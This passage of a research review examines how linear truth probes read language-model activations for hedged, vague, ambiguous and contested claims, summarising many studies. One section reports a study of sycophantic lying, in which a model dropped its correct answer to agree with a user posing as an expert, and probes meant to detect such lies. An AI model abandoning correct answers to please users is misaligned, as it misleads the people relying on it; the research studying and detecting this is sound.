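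To find out whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stabilities. They asked the model to judge each statement, challenged its answer three times and recorded how far its confidence moved each time. In each of the three subjects, the less stable beliefs moved more on average for 10 of the 12 models. The effects were small and often uncertain. Across the 36 combinations of model and subject, the 95 percent interval for the difference was above zero in 11, below zero in one and included zero in 24. The measure of movement also counts increases in confidence, so it does not show how often a model gave in.

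Graded stability measures how resilient a belief is, not the degree of belief or the degree of truth. A model can hold a false belief with perfect stability. The probabilities used to calculate stability are closer to degrees of belief, but the researchers caution that calibration does not make them the model's own credences. The absolute values of the stabilities also depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. A second estimation method pushed most stabilities close to 1 but largely preserved their order. Only statements that the probe classifies as true have a stability, so the method gives "A man of 1.78 m is tall" no score if the probe classifies it as false or groups it with the statements about invented cities.

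## Hedged claims and statements of probability

The word "probably" in "The parcel probably arrived on Monday" expresses a degree of confidence, which makes a probe's score for the sentence harder to interpret. A score of 0.7 could reflect the probability the model gives to the parcel having arrived on Monday, the model's confidence that the whole sentence, including "probably", is correct, or the degree of confidence that "probably" conveys. We need to know what makes a hedged sentence true before we can tell which score would be right.

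### What a hedge does to truth conditions

On the standard view, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, "Maybe it will rain tomorrow" is a claim about what some body of information leaves open, so someone can say it truthfully today even if tomorrow is dry. Threshold accounts extend this idea to degrees of likelihood by counting a hedged sentence as true if the probability of the claim inside the hedge passes a threshold. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, set the threshold for "probably" at 0.5. "Might" has a much lower threshold, and "must" has one close to 1. Von Fintel and Gillies (2010), in *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!*, likewise rank "must", "almost certainly", "presumably" and "might" from the strongest commitment to the weakest.

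People set different probability thresholds for the same hedge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42 percent. People also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if both are equally common. Some hedges are only polite, so somebody who writes "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be quite sure that the reader did.

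It is also unclear whose information determines whether a hedged claim is true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Katie says that Laura might be in the living room, but Julia knows that Laura flew to Hungary that morning. Katie's claim is true relative to what she knows but false relative to what she and Julia know together, and she seems right to take it back. In a case from Ian Hacking, the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, yet his claim seems false because a careful reading of the log would have ruled out the bay. The same problem arises when a language model processes a hedged sentence, because the model may encode information that the speaker lacked.

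Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, raises a harder puzzle about "It is not raining and it might be raining". The sentence sounds contradictory, and we can't coherently even suppose it. If both halves could be true together, we should be able to suppose that they are. But if they can't, then in classical logic "it might be raining" implies that it is raining, which is absurd. Yalcin responds by changing the semantics, so that "might" describes a body of information rather than the weather. MacFarlane describes a related view held by Sarah Moss, on which "it is likely to snow" picks out the probability assignments that make snow likely. On views like these, a researcher who labels a hedged sentence true or false has to choose a body of information to judge it against, because the facts about the weather don't settle the label alone.

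### One claim in four forms

Suppose Anna posted a parcel on Friday and knows that 70 percent of such parcels arrive on Monday. Hers arrived on Tuesday, and the model has the delivery record in its prompt. The table shows what a perfect probe would return for four sentences Anna might write, depending on what the probe tracks. The whole-sentence column uses Anna's information and a threshold of 0.5 for "probably". The last column is illustrative, because people understand words like "probably" differently.

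| Anna's sentence | Embedded claim | Whole sentence | Confidence conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel arrived on Monday | 0 | 0 | near 1 |
| The parcel probably arrived on Monday | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| The parcel possibly arrived on Monday | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| I doubt that the parcel arrived on Monday | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The last sentence is false as a whole because it reports Anna's state of mind, and someone who gives Monday a 70 percent chance does not doubt it. If we judge the sentences by the model's information instead of Anna's, those with "probably" and "possibly" also get a 0 in the whole-sentence column, which then matches the column for the embedded claim.

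Given what most people know, "Paris is probably in France" is true and "Paris is probably in Spain" is false, just like the versions without "probably". Adding "probably" to the usual training statements like these therefore can't show whether a probe tracks the embedded claim or the whole sentence. "It is unlikely that Paris is in Spain" can show which one it tracks, because the sentence is true and its embedded claim is false.

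### How models answer questions about hedged sentences

In their written answers, models often confuse a speaker's confidence in a claim with whether the claim is true. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) used sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. They tested 14 expressions of uncertainty on ten models and compared the answers with those of 94 people. Seven models gave numbers similar to people's. But when the models could check a statement against their own knowledge, its truth affected their estimates of the speaker's confidence much more than it affected people's.

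Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found similar confusion in ten newer open models. Their prompts had the form "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", with 18 different expressions and 500 true and 500 false claims. The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "I vaguely remember", the models were 50 percentage points more accurate when X was true. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate when X was false. If their answers had depended only on the truth of X, they would have answered yes more often to true claims in both cases. The reversal suggests that with "doubt" their answers depended on whether the doubt was justified, which is closer to evaluating the whole sentence.

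The models did much better when Nguyen and Salim told them not to check the facts. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, weakening the model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer also raised accuracy on false claims, from 59 to 71 percent. The model remained almost as good at judging whether the claims were true. So at least this model can partly separate the speaker's belief from the facts, but by default the facts affect its judgment of what the speaker believes.

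Hasan and colleagues tested whether 29 models could reason with hedges. For example, "probably A and B" implies "probably A", but "probably A" and "probably B" together do not imply "probably A and B". If A and B are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, the probability of both is only 0.36. Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on the questions where the right answer was yes or on those where it was no, whichever was lower. Only nine models beat chance, mostly because the others favoured one answer regardless of the logic. This bias affects the output, and the activations could still represent hedged sentences correctly, but the results are a reason not to assume that they do.

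### Stated confidence and accuracy inside the model

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with signs of its accuracy in its activations. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. In one prompt, they asked only for an answer. In another, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could answer correctly, without answering. They measured accuracy on each question by sampling 50 answers.

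They then trained one linear probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's scores correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. On test questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55 percent of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85 percent of the variation in stated confidence. But the cosine between their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer, which means the vectors were nearly at right angles. Moving an activation along the confidence direction would therefore hardly change the accuracy probe's score.

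A low cosine between two probes is, by itself, weak evidence that they use different signals. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, and different weight vectors can predict the same thing about equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. Removing all the accuracy directions from the activations left the confidence probe with 96 to 99 percent of its explanatory power, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96 percent. The two signals are largely separate, though they appear to overlap somewhat.

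The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar used differences between averages instead of regression weights, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only had to give a rating. When the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response, the cosine dropped as low as −0.63, so the two directions were partly opposed.

The confidence direction affects what models write. Adding it to Mistral's activations raised the average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 64.7 to 99.0, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23.1. However, a rating from 0 to 100 differs from a verbal hedge like "probably". The accuracy probe also differs from a truth probe, since it predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, not whether a sentence is true.

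Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied verbal hedging, such as "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". They define the uncertainty of an answer as 1 minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing it, and they had another language model estimate this. In three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, moving activations along a single direction made the models hedge more or less. They also compared hedging with how much a model's answers varied in meaning when it answered the same question repeatedly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on a third. Part of the mismatch arises because a model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses a lot of uncertainty, but its answers do not vary.

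### Whether a model uses hedges consistently

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 11 datasets. For every sentence a model wrote, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the model's confidence in the sentence as the share of answers that did not contradict it. They then averaged the confidences of all the sentences that used the same hedge. If a model wrote "perhaps" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its value for "perhaps" would be 0.7.

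On new questions from the same dataset, these averages missed the model's confidence by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets they missed by 0.12 to 0.29, and GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this similarity came from including sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B but stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. A researcher who used a model's own hedges as confidence labels for training a probe would therefore get labels whose meaning changes with the subject. However, the study measures confidence by agreement between answers, and a model can consistently repeat the same mistake.

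Different measures of confidence can also move in different directions within one conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four of them while a user followed up on a model's answer:

- the confidence the model stated
- the probability of the words in its answer
- the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true
- the score of a linear probe, which Tran trained on first answers and then left unchanged.

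When the user simply asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell, although its accuracy stayed about the same. The probability it assigned to its own words often rose, and the probability it assigned to "true" barely moved. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 trivia questions that the model got wrong both times. The score also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user had supplied.

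Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model will stick to an answer, not whether the answer is true. It is also possible that a second turn raises every score by a similar amount and that truth still affects the score. The probe's score fell when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which fits both explanations. The pattern held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold in four other models.

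Stated confidence may likewise reflect a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's truth. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, reported their confidence and later decided whether to give the answer or abstain. The reported confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. However, the confidence is at least partly determined before the model writes the number. In the steering experiments of *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), changing activations just after the answer strongly affected the confidence the model later reported, while changing those over the answer's first token did not.

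### A test with matched sentences

No published experiment seems to have added hedges to true and false statements and then reapplied a truth probe, so the evidence on how probes handle hedges is indirect. The closest experiment, *Mapping Clinical Doubt* (Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh, 2025), compared the activations of three small models for 3,114 pairs of prompts, one with a word like "must" and the other with a word like "might". In Llama-3.2-1B, the average distance between the two activations grew from 2.67 in the first layer to 31.96 in the last.

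This increase is hard to interpret. Both prompts in a pair list the two words as options and differ only in ending with the letter A or B, so the distance may reflect the letters rather than the words. In one example, "Governments and technology companies must do more to protect online privacy", "must" expresses obligation, not certainty. Most importantly for truth probes, a distance has no direction, so it doesn't show whether a probe's score would change.

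*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) has a more suitable design. It adds phrases such as "very confidently" and "I'm not sure" to correct and incorrect answers, but it uses language models to grade the answers instead of probing activations. Sridhar and colleagues report that the graders were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

A direct test could start with a probe trained on plain statements. The researcher would put "It is likely that" or "It is unlikely that" in front of each statement in many pairs like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". The claim and its full stop would still come last, where the probe is applied. The test should use facts that the model reliably gets right. If the model has no other information about a claim, a hedge is weaker evidence for it than a flat assertion, so even a perfect probe for the embedded claim could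 give the hedged version a lower score.

For each wording, the researcher would average the raw scores of the true claims and of the false claims, then calculate the midpoint of the two averages (the overall level) and the gap between them. Both are needed because added text can shift all scores together. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found such a shift when it applied a probe trained on plain text to text in a chat format. The probe's offset changed but its direction still worked, so the paper reports gaps instead of absolute scores. The table shows what to expect from four kinds of probe, compared with the plain statements.

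| What the probe tracks | Gap with "likely" | Gap with "unlikely" | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded claim | same | same | same |
| Whole sentence | same | reversed | same |
| Speaker's confidence | near zero | near zero | higher with "likely" than with "unlikely" |
| Embedded claim and hedge words | same | same | shifts with the words |

Suppose a probe gives plain statements a score of 3 if they are true and −3 if they are false, so the gap between the scores is 6 and their level, or average, is 0. If adding "unlikely" changes the scores to 2 and −4, the gap is still 6 but the level falls to −1. The probe still tracks the embedded claim, but the added wording lowers both scores by 1. If the score were instead −3 when the embedded claim is true and 3 when it is false, the probe would be tracking the whole sentence. If both scores were −2, it might be tracking the speaker's confidence.

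A gap near zero could also mean that the unusual wording has pulled the activations of true and false statements together, as in the experiments by Haller and colleagues. The researcher could check this by training a new probe on the hedged sentences, labeled by whether the embedded claims are true. If the new probe restored the gap, the activations would still contain the information and the original direction would have missed it, as Haller and colleagues found with negated statements.

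Researchers also need controls for the hedge words themselves, since a probe that merely reacted to them could wrongly flag careful answers. One control uses a hedge word without hedging the claim, as in "The likely winner said that Paris is in France". Another compares "unlikely" with "not unlikely", which contains the same word but means nearly the opposite. A third keeps the words fixed and varies a number, from "There is a 10 percent chance that Paris is in France" to "There is a 90 percent chance that Paris is in France". To check that the probe doesn't just respond to larger numbers, researchers could use the same numbers where they don't affect the claim's probability, as in "Page 10 of the atlas shows that Paris is in France".

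A game of chance can separate the truth of a sentence hedged with "likely" from the truth of the claim embedded in it. Known facts can't, because the sentence and the claim then have the same truth value. If an urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones and somebody draws a blue ball, "It was likely that the ball would be red" is true, although the ball was not red. With the urn's contents and the result of the draw both in the prompt, a researcher could label the whole sentence from the contents and the embedded claim from the result, with little room for dispute over whose information counts.

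## Vague, ambiguous and contested claims

No factual record can supply the right label for a borderline case of a vague word such as "tall". Researchers can still raise a man's stated height one centimetre at a time and measure how the probe's reading changes. An early experiment of this kind used temperatures.

### Temperature words in an early model

In *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, Misra and Rayz (2021) tested RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model trained to fill in missing words. Their version was also trained in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model estimated the probability that a sentence such as "It is 40°F inside" entails a second one such as "It is cold inside". The second sentence used "freezing", "cold", "cool", "warm" or "hot". The 13,410 pairs covered every whole degree from −50 to 122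 in Fahrenheit and without a unit, and from −50 to 50 in Celsius. The table shows two of the cases without a unit.

| | freezing | cold | cool | warm | hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees in the bedroom | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 70 degrees in the living room | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.928 | 0.902 | 0.713 |

At 70 degrees, "cool" and "warm" both score above 0.9, which might be reasonable for a room that is a little of each. The score of 0.962 for "cool" at 0 degrees is harder to justify.

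The scores, plotted against temperature, resembled the curves of fuzzy set theory, in which each temperature belongs to "warm" to some degree. Zadeh proposed that "very" squares such a degree, so a man who is tall to degree 0.8 is very tall to degree 0.64. Misra and Rayz found that raising the scores for "warm" to a power of about 2 came closest to the scores for "hot", as if "hot" meant "very warm". The fit is loose. At 70 degrees, "warm" scored 0.902, which gives 0.81 when squared, but "hot" scored 0.713. The colder words showed no such pattern, and at 50°C the model gave "cold" a higher score than "hot". When no unit was given, the scores resembled those for Fahrenheit, probably because much of the model's training text was American.

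Misra and Rayz caution that a probability of entailment is not a degree of membership. They also smoothed the scores to produce their curves, because the scores were noisy. Smoothing can turn a sudden jump into a slope and scattered points into a line, so the curves alone don't show how gradually the model's judgements changed.

Later tests of graded words have also tended to measure what models write. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) uses patterns such as "warm or even hot" and "warm or even tasty" to test whether a model groups adjectives by scale. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a model converted ten intensity words into numbers and blurred some distinctions between them. The experiment had no human comparison, so the blurring may reflect English usage rather than a fault in the model.

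A model can also order things correctly on a scale without being able to say where any of them lies. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) tested seven commercial models on the positions of Japanese and South Korean political parties. The models did two and a half times as well as the best constant answer when ordering four parties, but worse than a constant answer when placing a single party on the same scale. Supplying the true values raised their placement scores almost to the maximum, so they were able to use the scale. A truth probe might likewise rank men correctly by height without sensibly indicating where "tall" begins.

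### A series of heights

Nobody seems to have published the corresponding test for a truth probe, but it would be simple to run. A researcher would apply a probe trained on clear cases to 61 sentences, from "A man whose height is 1.50 m is tall" to "A man whose height is 2.10 m is tall", raising the height by one centimetre each time. The scores could rise smoothly, jump at some height, or go up and down without a pattern.

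The researcher should look at raw scores, because the logistic function can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose the raw score rises by 0.2 per centimetre and crosses zero at 1.80 m. The logistic function then gives 0.12 at 1.70 m, 0.40 at 1.78 m and 0.88 at 1.90 m. If w were ten times as long, the same activations would give 0.02 at 1.78 m and 0.98 at 1.82 m, which looks like a sharp boundary.

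Noise is easier to recognise if each height appears in several wordings, such as "At 1.78 m, he is tall". If the scores at one height have a standard deviation of 1 across ten wordings, their average has a standard error of about 0.3, which would hide the rise of 0.2 between neighbouring heights. The overall slope would still be clear, because the average rises by 4 over 20 centimetres.

The most important control is a second series that ends in "is taller than 1.80 m". This phrase has an exact boundary, so the scores should jump at 1.80 m. Comparing the two series narrows down the possible explanations.

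| "is tall" | "is taller than 1.80 m" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Jump | The reading is graded where the word is vague |
| Slope | Slope | The model or the probe handles heights imprecisely |
| Jump | Jump | The reading has a cutoff for "tall" |
| Noise | Jump | The probe can read exact comparisons but not "tall" |
| Noise | Noise | The probe does not work on sentences about height |

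In a third series, with "is short", the scores should fall as height increases. If they don't, the probe may simply be responding to larger numbers. Adding "for a jockey" or "for a basketball player" should move the curve, since such adjectives depend on a comparison group (*Is the Red Square Big?*, 2019). Four-year-olds adjust to the group, but the image models in that study did not learn to do so in general. RoBERTa's trouble with Celsius is a reason to repeat the series in feet and inches. The scores for "is tall" should also level off at both ends, near those of plainly false and plainly true statements. If they keep rising beyond 2.10 m, the probe may be tracking height rather than whether the man is tall.

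A gradual change in the probe's reading would be consistent with both degrees of truth and uncertainty about an exact cutoff, so it would not show which theory of vagueness is right. It would at least show that the reading changes with the fact that makes the statement borderline.

A probe is more likely to give intermediate scores if its training data includes unclear cases. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress with an AUROC of 0.945. Many tweets carry no partisan signal, and the probe scores these near the boundary, presumably because such tweets come from both parties.

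### Ambiguous questions

Researchers have studied ambiguity in activations more directly than vagueness. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" is ambiguous because it names no country, and adding "in Russia" fixes that. They took pairs like this from two datasets, averaged the activations over each question's tokens, and trained on 400 questions of each kind. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes were right 91 to 97 percent of the time.

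Most of the signal lay in very few of the thousands of numbers in each activation. A single number was enough for each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B needed three. The same numbers stood out in both datasets, and probes using only these numbers transferred from one dataset to the other. The signal appeared early, with accuracy in Gemma passing 90 percent by the second layer.

The length of the questions could explain much of this. The clear version is usually the ambiguous version with a few words added. In many language models, a few coordinates take extremely large values at the first token. If such a coordinate is 300 there and close to 0 elsewhere, its average is 30 over a ten-token question and 25 over a twelve-token one. A probe could then separate the questions by length using only this average from an early layer. Zhang and colleagues also tested their small probes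 on 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions and got 89 to 98.5 percent right, but trivia questions also tend to be long and detailed. A better control would add words that leave the ambiguity in place, as in "Who was the president in 1989, by the way?"

Zhang and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the models would stop answering ambiguous questions directly. Changing three numbers in Llama made it decline or ask for clarification in 52 percent of cases from one dataset, where it had previously answered every time. Changing one number had less effect in Mistral (18 percent) and Gemma (13 percent). These numbers clearly influence behaviour, but the direction of the change may represent declining rather than ambiguity, because the researchers found it by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones that the model had already declined to answer.

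Ambiguity can come from a word's meaning as well as from missing context. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that borderline cases remain even after one of these meanings is chosen. Anyone labelling "This post is harmful" true or false has to choose a meaning and then decide which borderline cases count.

A truth probe can help show which meaning of an ambiguous sentence a model has adopted. A researcher can apply the probe to the sentence and to versions that spell out each meaning. Suppose "Every adult is somebody's offspring" scores 3 and "Every adult is a young person" scores −3. If "Every adult is a child" scores 2.8, the model has probably adopted the first meaning. A score near 0 is less informative because the model may represent both meanings or neither.

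### How premises, evidence and questions change the reading

No one can judge whether "The children are wet" is true without knowing which children it is about. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how probes respond when earlier text supplies this kind of information. They told a model it was looking at a picture, gave it a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water", and then measured the probe's score for the claim that the children are wet. In a second dataset, the claims were answers to school science questions and the premises were relevant facts. They probed two Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo-7B.

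Relevant premises had a large effect on probe scores. In the smaller Llama model, a logistic-regression probe trained without premises gave the science answers an average score of 0.50 when they stood alone, compared with 0.78 for answers that followed from the premises and 0.24 for answers that contradicted them.

For the same probe, irrelevant text also moved a claim's score about as far as real evidence did, though not always in the same direction. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with unrelated statements or random characters and divided the size of the resulting change in score by the size of the change from the real premises. The typical ratio was 0.90 for unrelated statements and 1.04 for random characters. Training the probe on examples with premises lowered the ratios to 0.58 and 0.52.

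The researchers also marked some premises as incorrect, to test whether the probe's output would follow what the text asserts or the model's own evaluation of the premise. In its later layers, the version of OLMo trained to follow instructions responded more to what the text asserted. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even if they conflict with its own evaluation. A probe's score for a disputed claim at the end of a persuasive article may therefore partly reflect what the article asserts.

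The direction seems to play a part in the model's reasoning. In the larger Llama model, moving the activations of premises marked true backwards along this direction lowered the scores of claims that followed from those premises by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the scores of claims that contradicted them.

*How Context Shapes Truth* measures how far a passage of evidence rotates a model's truth direction. For each claim, the experimenters prompt the model once to support it and once to refute it, then subtract one activation from the other so that the difference points from false to true. They do this with and without the passage and measure the angle between the two differences. In four models, the angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones. It then stayed level or rose again, depending on the model and dataset.

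In three of the models, the late rise occurred for claims checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and for passages that contradicted what the model had learned. For the PolitiFact claims, relevant evidence turned the direction further in the last layer than random text did, by 12 to 14 degrees in Llama and 18 to 21 degrees in Mistral. In the two smaller models, relevant evidence turned it about as far as random text did, or slightly less far.

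This angle does not depend on which claims are true, because reversing a claim's label reverses both differences and leaves the angle between them the same. It shows how evidence changes the contrast between supporting a claim and refuting it, which is not quite the same as truth. But researchers could use it on contested claims, because it needs no agreed labels.

The direction for simple facts also turns by almost 90 degrees when the prompt first asks whether the statement is correct. This effect remained when Poulis and colleagues gave both prompts the same last token. Different questions produced similar directions, so the presence of a question seems to matter more than its exact wording. Asking can also help probes transfer. Probes trained on sums with two operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and joined facts when the prompt included a question, but transferred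 poorly without one. The height series should therefore include prompts with and without the question, since asking for a verdict might make probe scores change abruptly with height instead of gradually.

Their results on difficult tasks suggest another explanation for middling scores. A probe trained directly on statements about how many of five cities lie in a country had an AUROC of only 0.82. With the question added, a probe trained on sums with three operations scored 0.59. Judging whether someone is an effective prime minister also means combining many facts. A score near 0.5 could mean that the model has not combined them by the layer being probed, even if one answer is clearly better.

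### Five types of truth

Ying and colleagues asked whether models represent truth in the same way across very different subjects. They collected statements of five types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
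| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

A language model wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, half of them true. For ethics, the researchers took 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset and followed each with "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B a science or mathematics question, then asked it again after a user with an invented expert biography had proposed an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the user, which happened 8.5 percent of the time. In the comparison cases, the user proposed the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they instructed the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted a true statement as a lie because it broke that instruction.

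Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes transferred among the five types, but the AUROC was about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe, so the activations contain a direction that works for every dataset, even though training on one type does not find it.

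On expectation-inverted lying, a probe that tracked plain truth would have an AUROC of 0, because it would rank every "lie" above every "honest" statement, while a probe that tracked obedience to the instruction would score 1. The probes' score of 0.55 shows that they did neither consistently. Conversely, a probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, as if it had partly learned to rank false statements above true ones. The joint probe succeeded even though its labels count "Paris is in France" as honest after one prompt and as a lie after another. It must therefore detect something broader than whether a sentence is true, perhaps whether the sentence is the right thing to say in that conversation.

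Sycophantic answers raise a different difficulty, because a model might change its answer after hearing from an apparent expert without lying. In that case, a high truth-probe score for the new answer would be correct. A probe trained on these cases could still distinguish them from the comparison cases, so the activations contained some trace of the change. Chat training appears to have made sycophancy more distinct from the other types. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements detected it with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

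### How geometry predicts transfer

The ordinary cosine between two probes' weight vectors predicted only moderately well whether one probe would work on the other's data. It explained 56 percent of the variation in AUROC (an R² of 0.56). Ying and colleagues got an R² of 0.98 from a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine:

similarity = a·Σb / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb))

Here a and b are the two weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose a is (1, 3) and b is (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But if the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, the new measure is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes give most statements similar scores because their weights differ only on the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first.

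The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on data of that type and classifies it almost perfectly, so the other predictably does well to the extent that their scores agree. The finding is more useful as a warning about ordinary cosines. The right angle that Poulis and colleagues reported is based on an ordinary cosine and may exaggerate how much a question changes the reading. But they also found that probes transferred poorly between the two prompts at some layers, so the change was real. For contested claims, researchers could correlate a factual probe's scores with an ethical probe's without labelling the claims.

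To test whether general and specific truth directions coexist, Ying and colleagues removed the shared directions one at a time. The first shared direction classified every type of data, with accuracies from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on a test about insider trading. After the removals, each type still had its own directions, which classified that type well but the others hardly better than chance. In the smaller Llama model, adding most of the specific directions to the activations slightly increased the advantage of correct answers over incorrect ones, while adding the general direction reduced it. A contested subject could therefore have its own truth directions, which a probe trained on settled facts would miss.

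### Contested moral, political and scientific claims

The five types contain few if any contested claims. Ying and colleagues asked for simple and uncontroversial facts, removed ambiguous examples by hand and described their ethical data as behaviour "generally recognized as ethical". The transfer to ethics therefore shows that a probe trained on facts can recognise moral verdicts that people agree on. But the verdict that seems true in these cases is also the popular one and the one a polite assistant would give, so the result doesn't show which of these properties the probe tracks. Jayabahu had the same problem with the secret bit and the prescribed answer, and could distinguish them only on trials where they differed. A claim such as "Eating meat is wrong" separates some of these properties, but it has no agreed label to show which one a truth probe should follow.

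A single score may also miss some of what a model's activations represent about a moral dilemma. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports separate directions for six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The direction for a dilemma partly combined those of the conflicting concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict. The study concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". If so, a score of 0.5 on a dilemma need not mean that the model half believes either answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied the consequences, the emotional weight and how close the people involved were, and found that a model's sensitivity to such details is present in its activations, so a score for one version of a dilemma may not hold for another.

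*Persona Perspectives* (2026) sets out a test in which a model is told to answer as a liberal or as a conservative, and probes then score 360 controversial statements on 12 topics. The probes are trained on uncontroversial statements without any persona. The hypothesis is that a claim of massive fraud in the 2020 US election will score as true under the conservative persona and as false under the liberal one. The evidence contradicts that claim, so the dispute is about facts, not standards. A score that changed with the persona would suggest that the probe follows what the persona would say. Researchers could also test uncontroversial statements under both personas. If "Paris is in Spain" scored as false under both while the score for the election claim changed, the persona would be affecting only the politically charged statements.

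Partisanship can distort a truth score even without a persona. Suppose a probe computes truth plus half of a partisan signal. Statements about cities have no partisan signal, so the fault would not show up in training. But if two false claims, each with a truth value of −1, favour opposite parties and have partisan signals of 2 and −2, the probe scores them 0 and −2, although they are equally false. *The Amplifying Mirror* shows that models represent partisanship strongly enough to make this a realistic concern. A test set should therefore contain settled claims that favour the left and settled claims that favour the right, with true and false examples of each.

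An unsettled scientific claim may have a definite truth value that nobody yet knows. A probe's score on such a claim is best read as a degree of belief that responds to evidence. A researcher could test this by adding a study's results to the prompt and checking that the score moves in the right direction, and by more than it does after an irrelevant passage of the same length. The comparison with an irrelevant passage is essential given what Schouten and colleagues found with random characters.

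Disagreement among people can help identify contested statements before anyone applies a probe. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders across 14 studies. The models agreed with the coders much less on texts the coders disagreed about. But the coders may have disagreed because the text or the labelling instructions were unclear, or because their values differed. As with soft labels, separating these causes would require a record of the coders' reasons.

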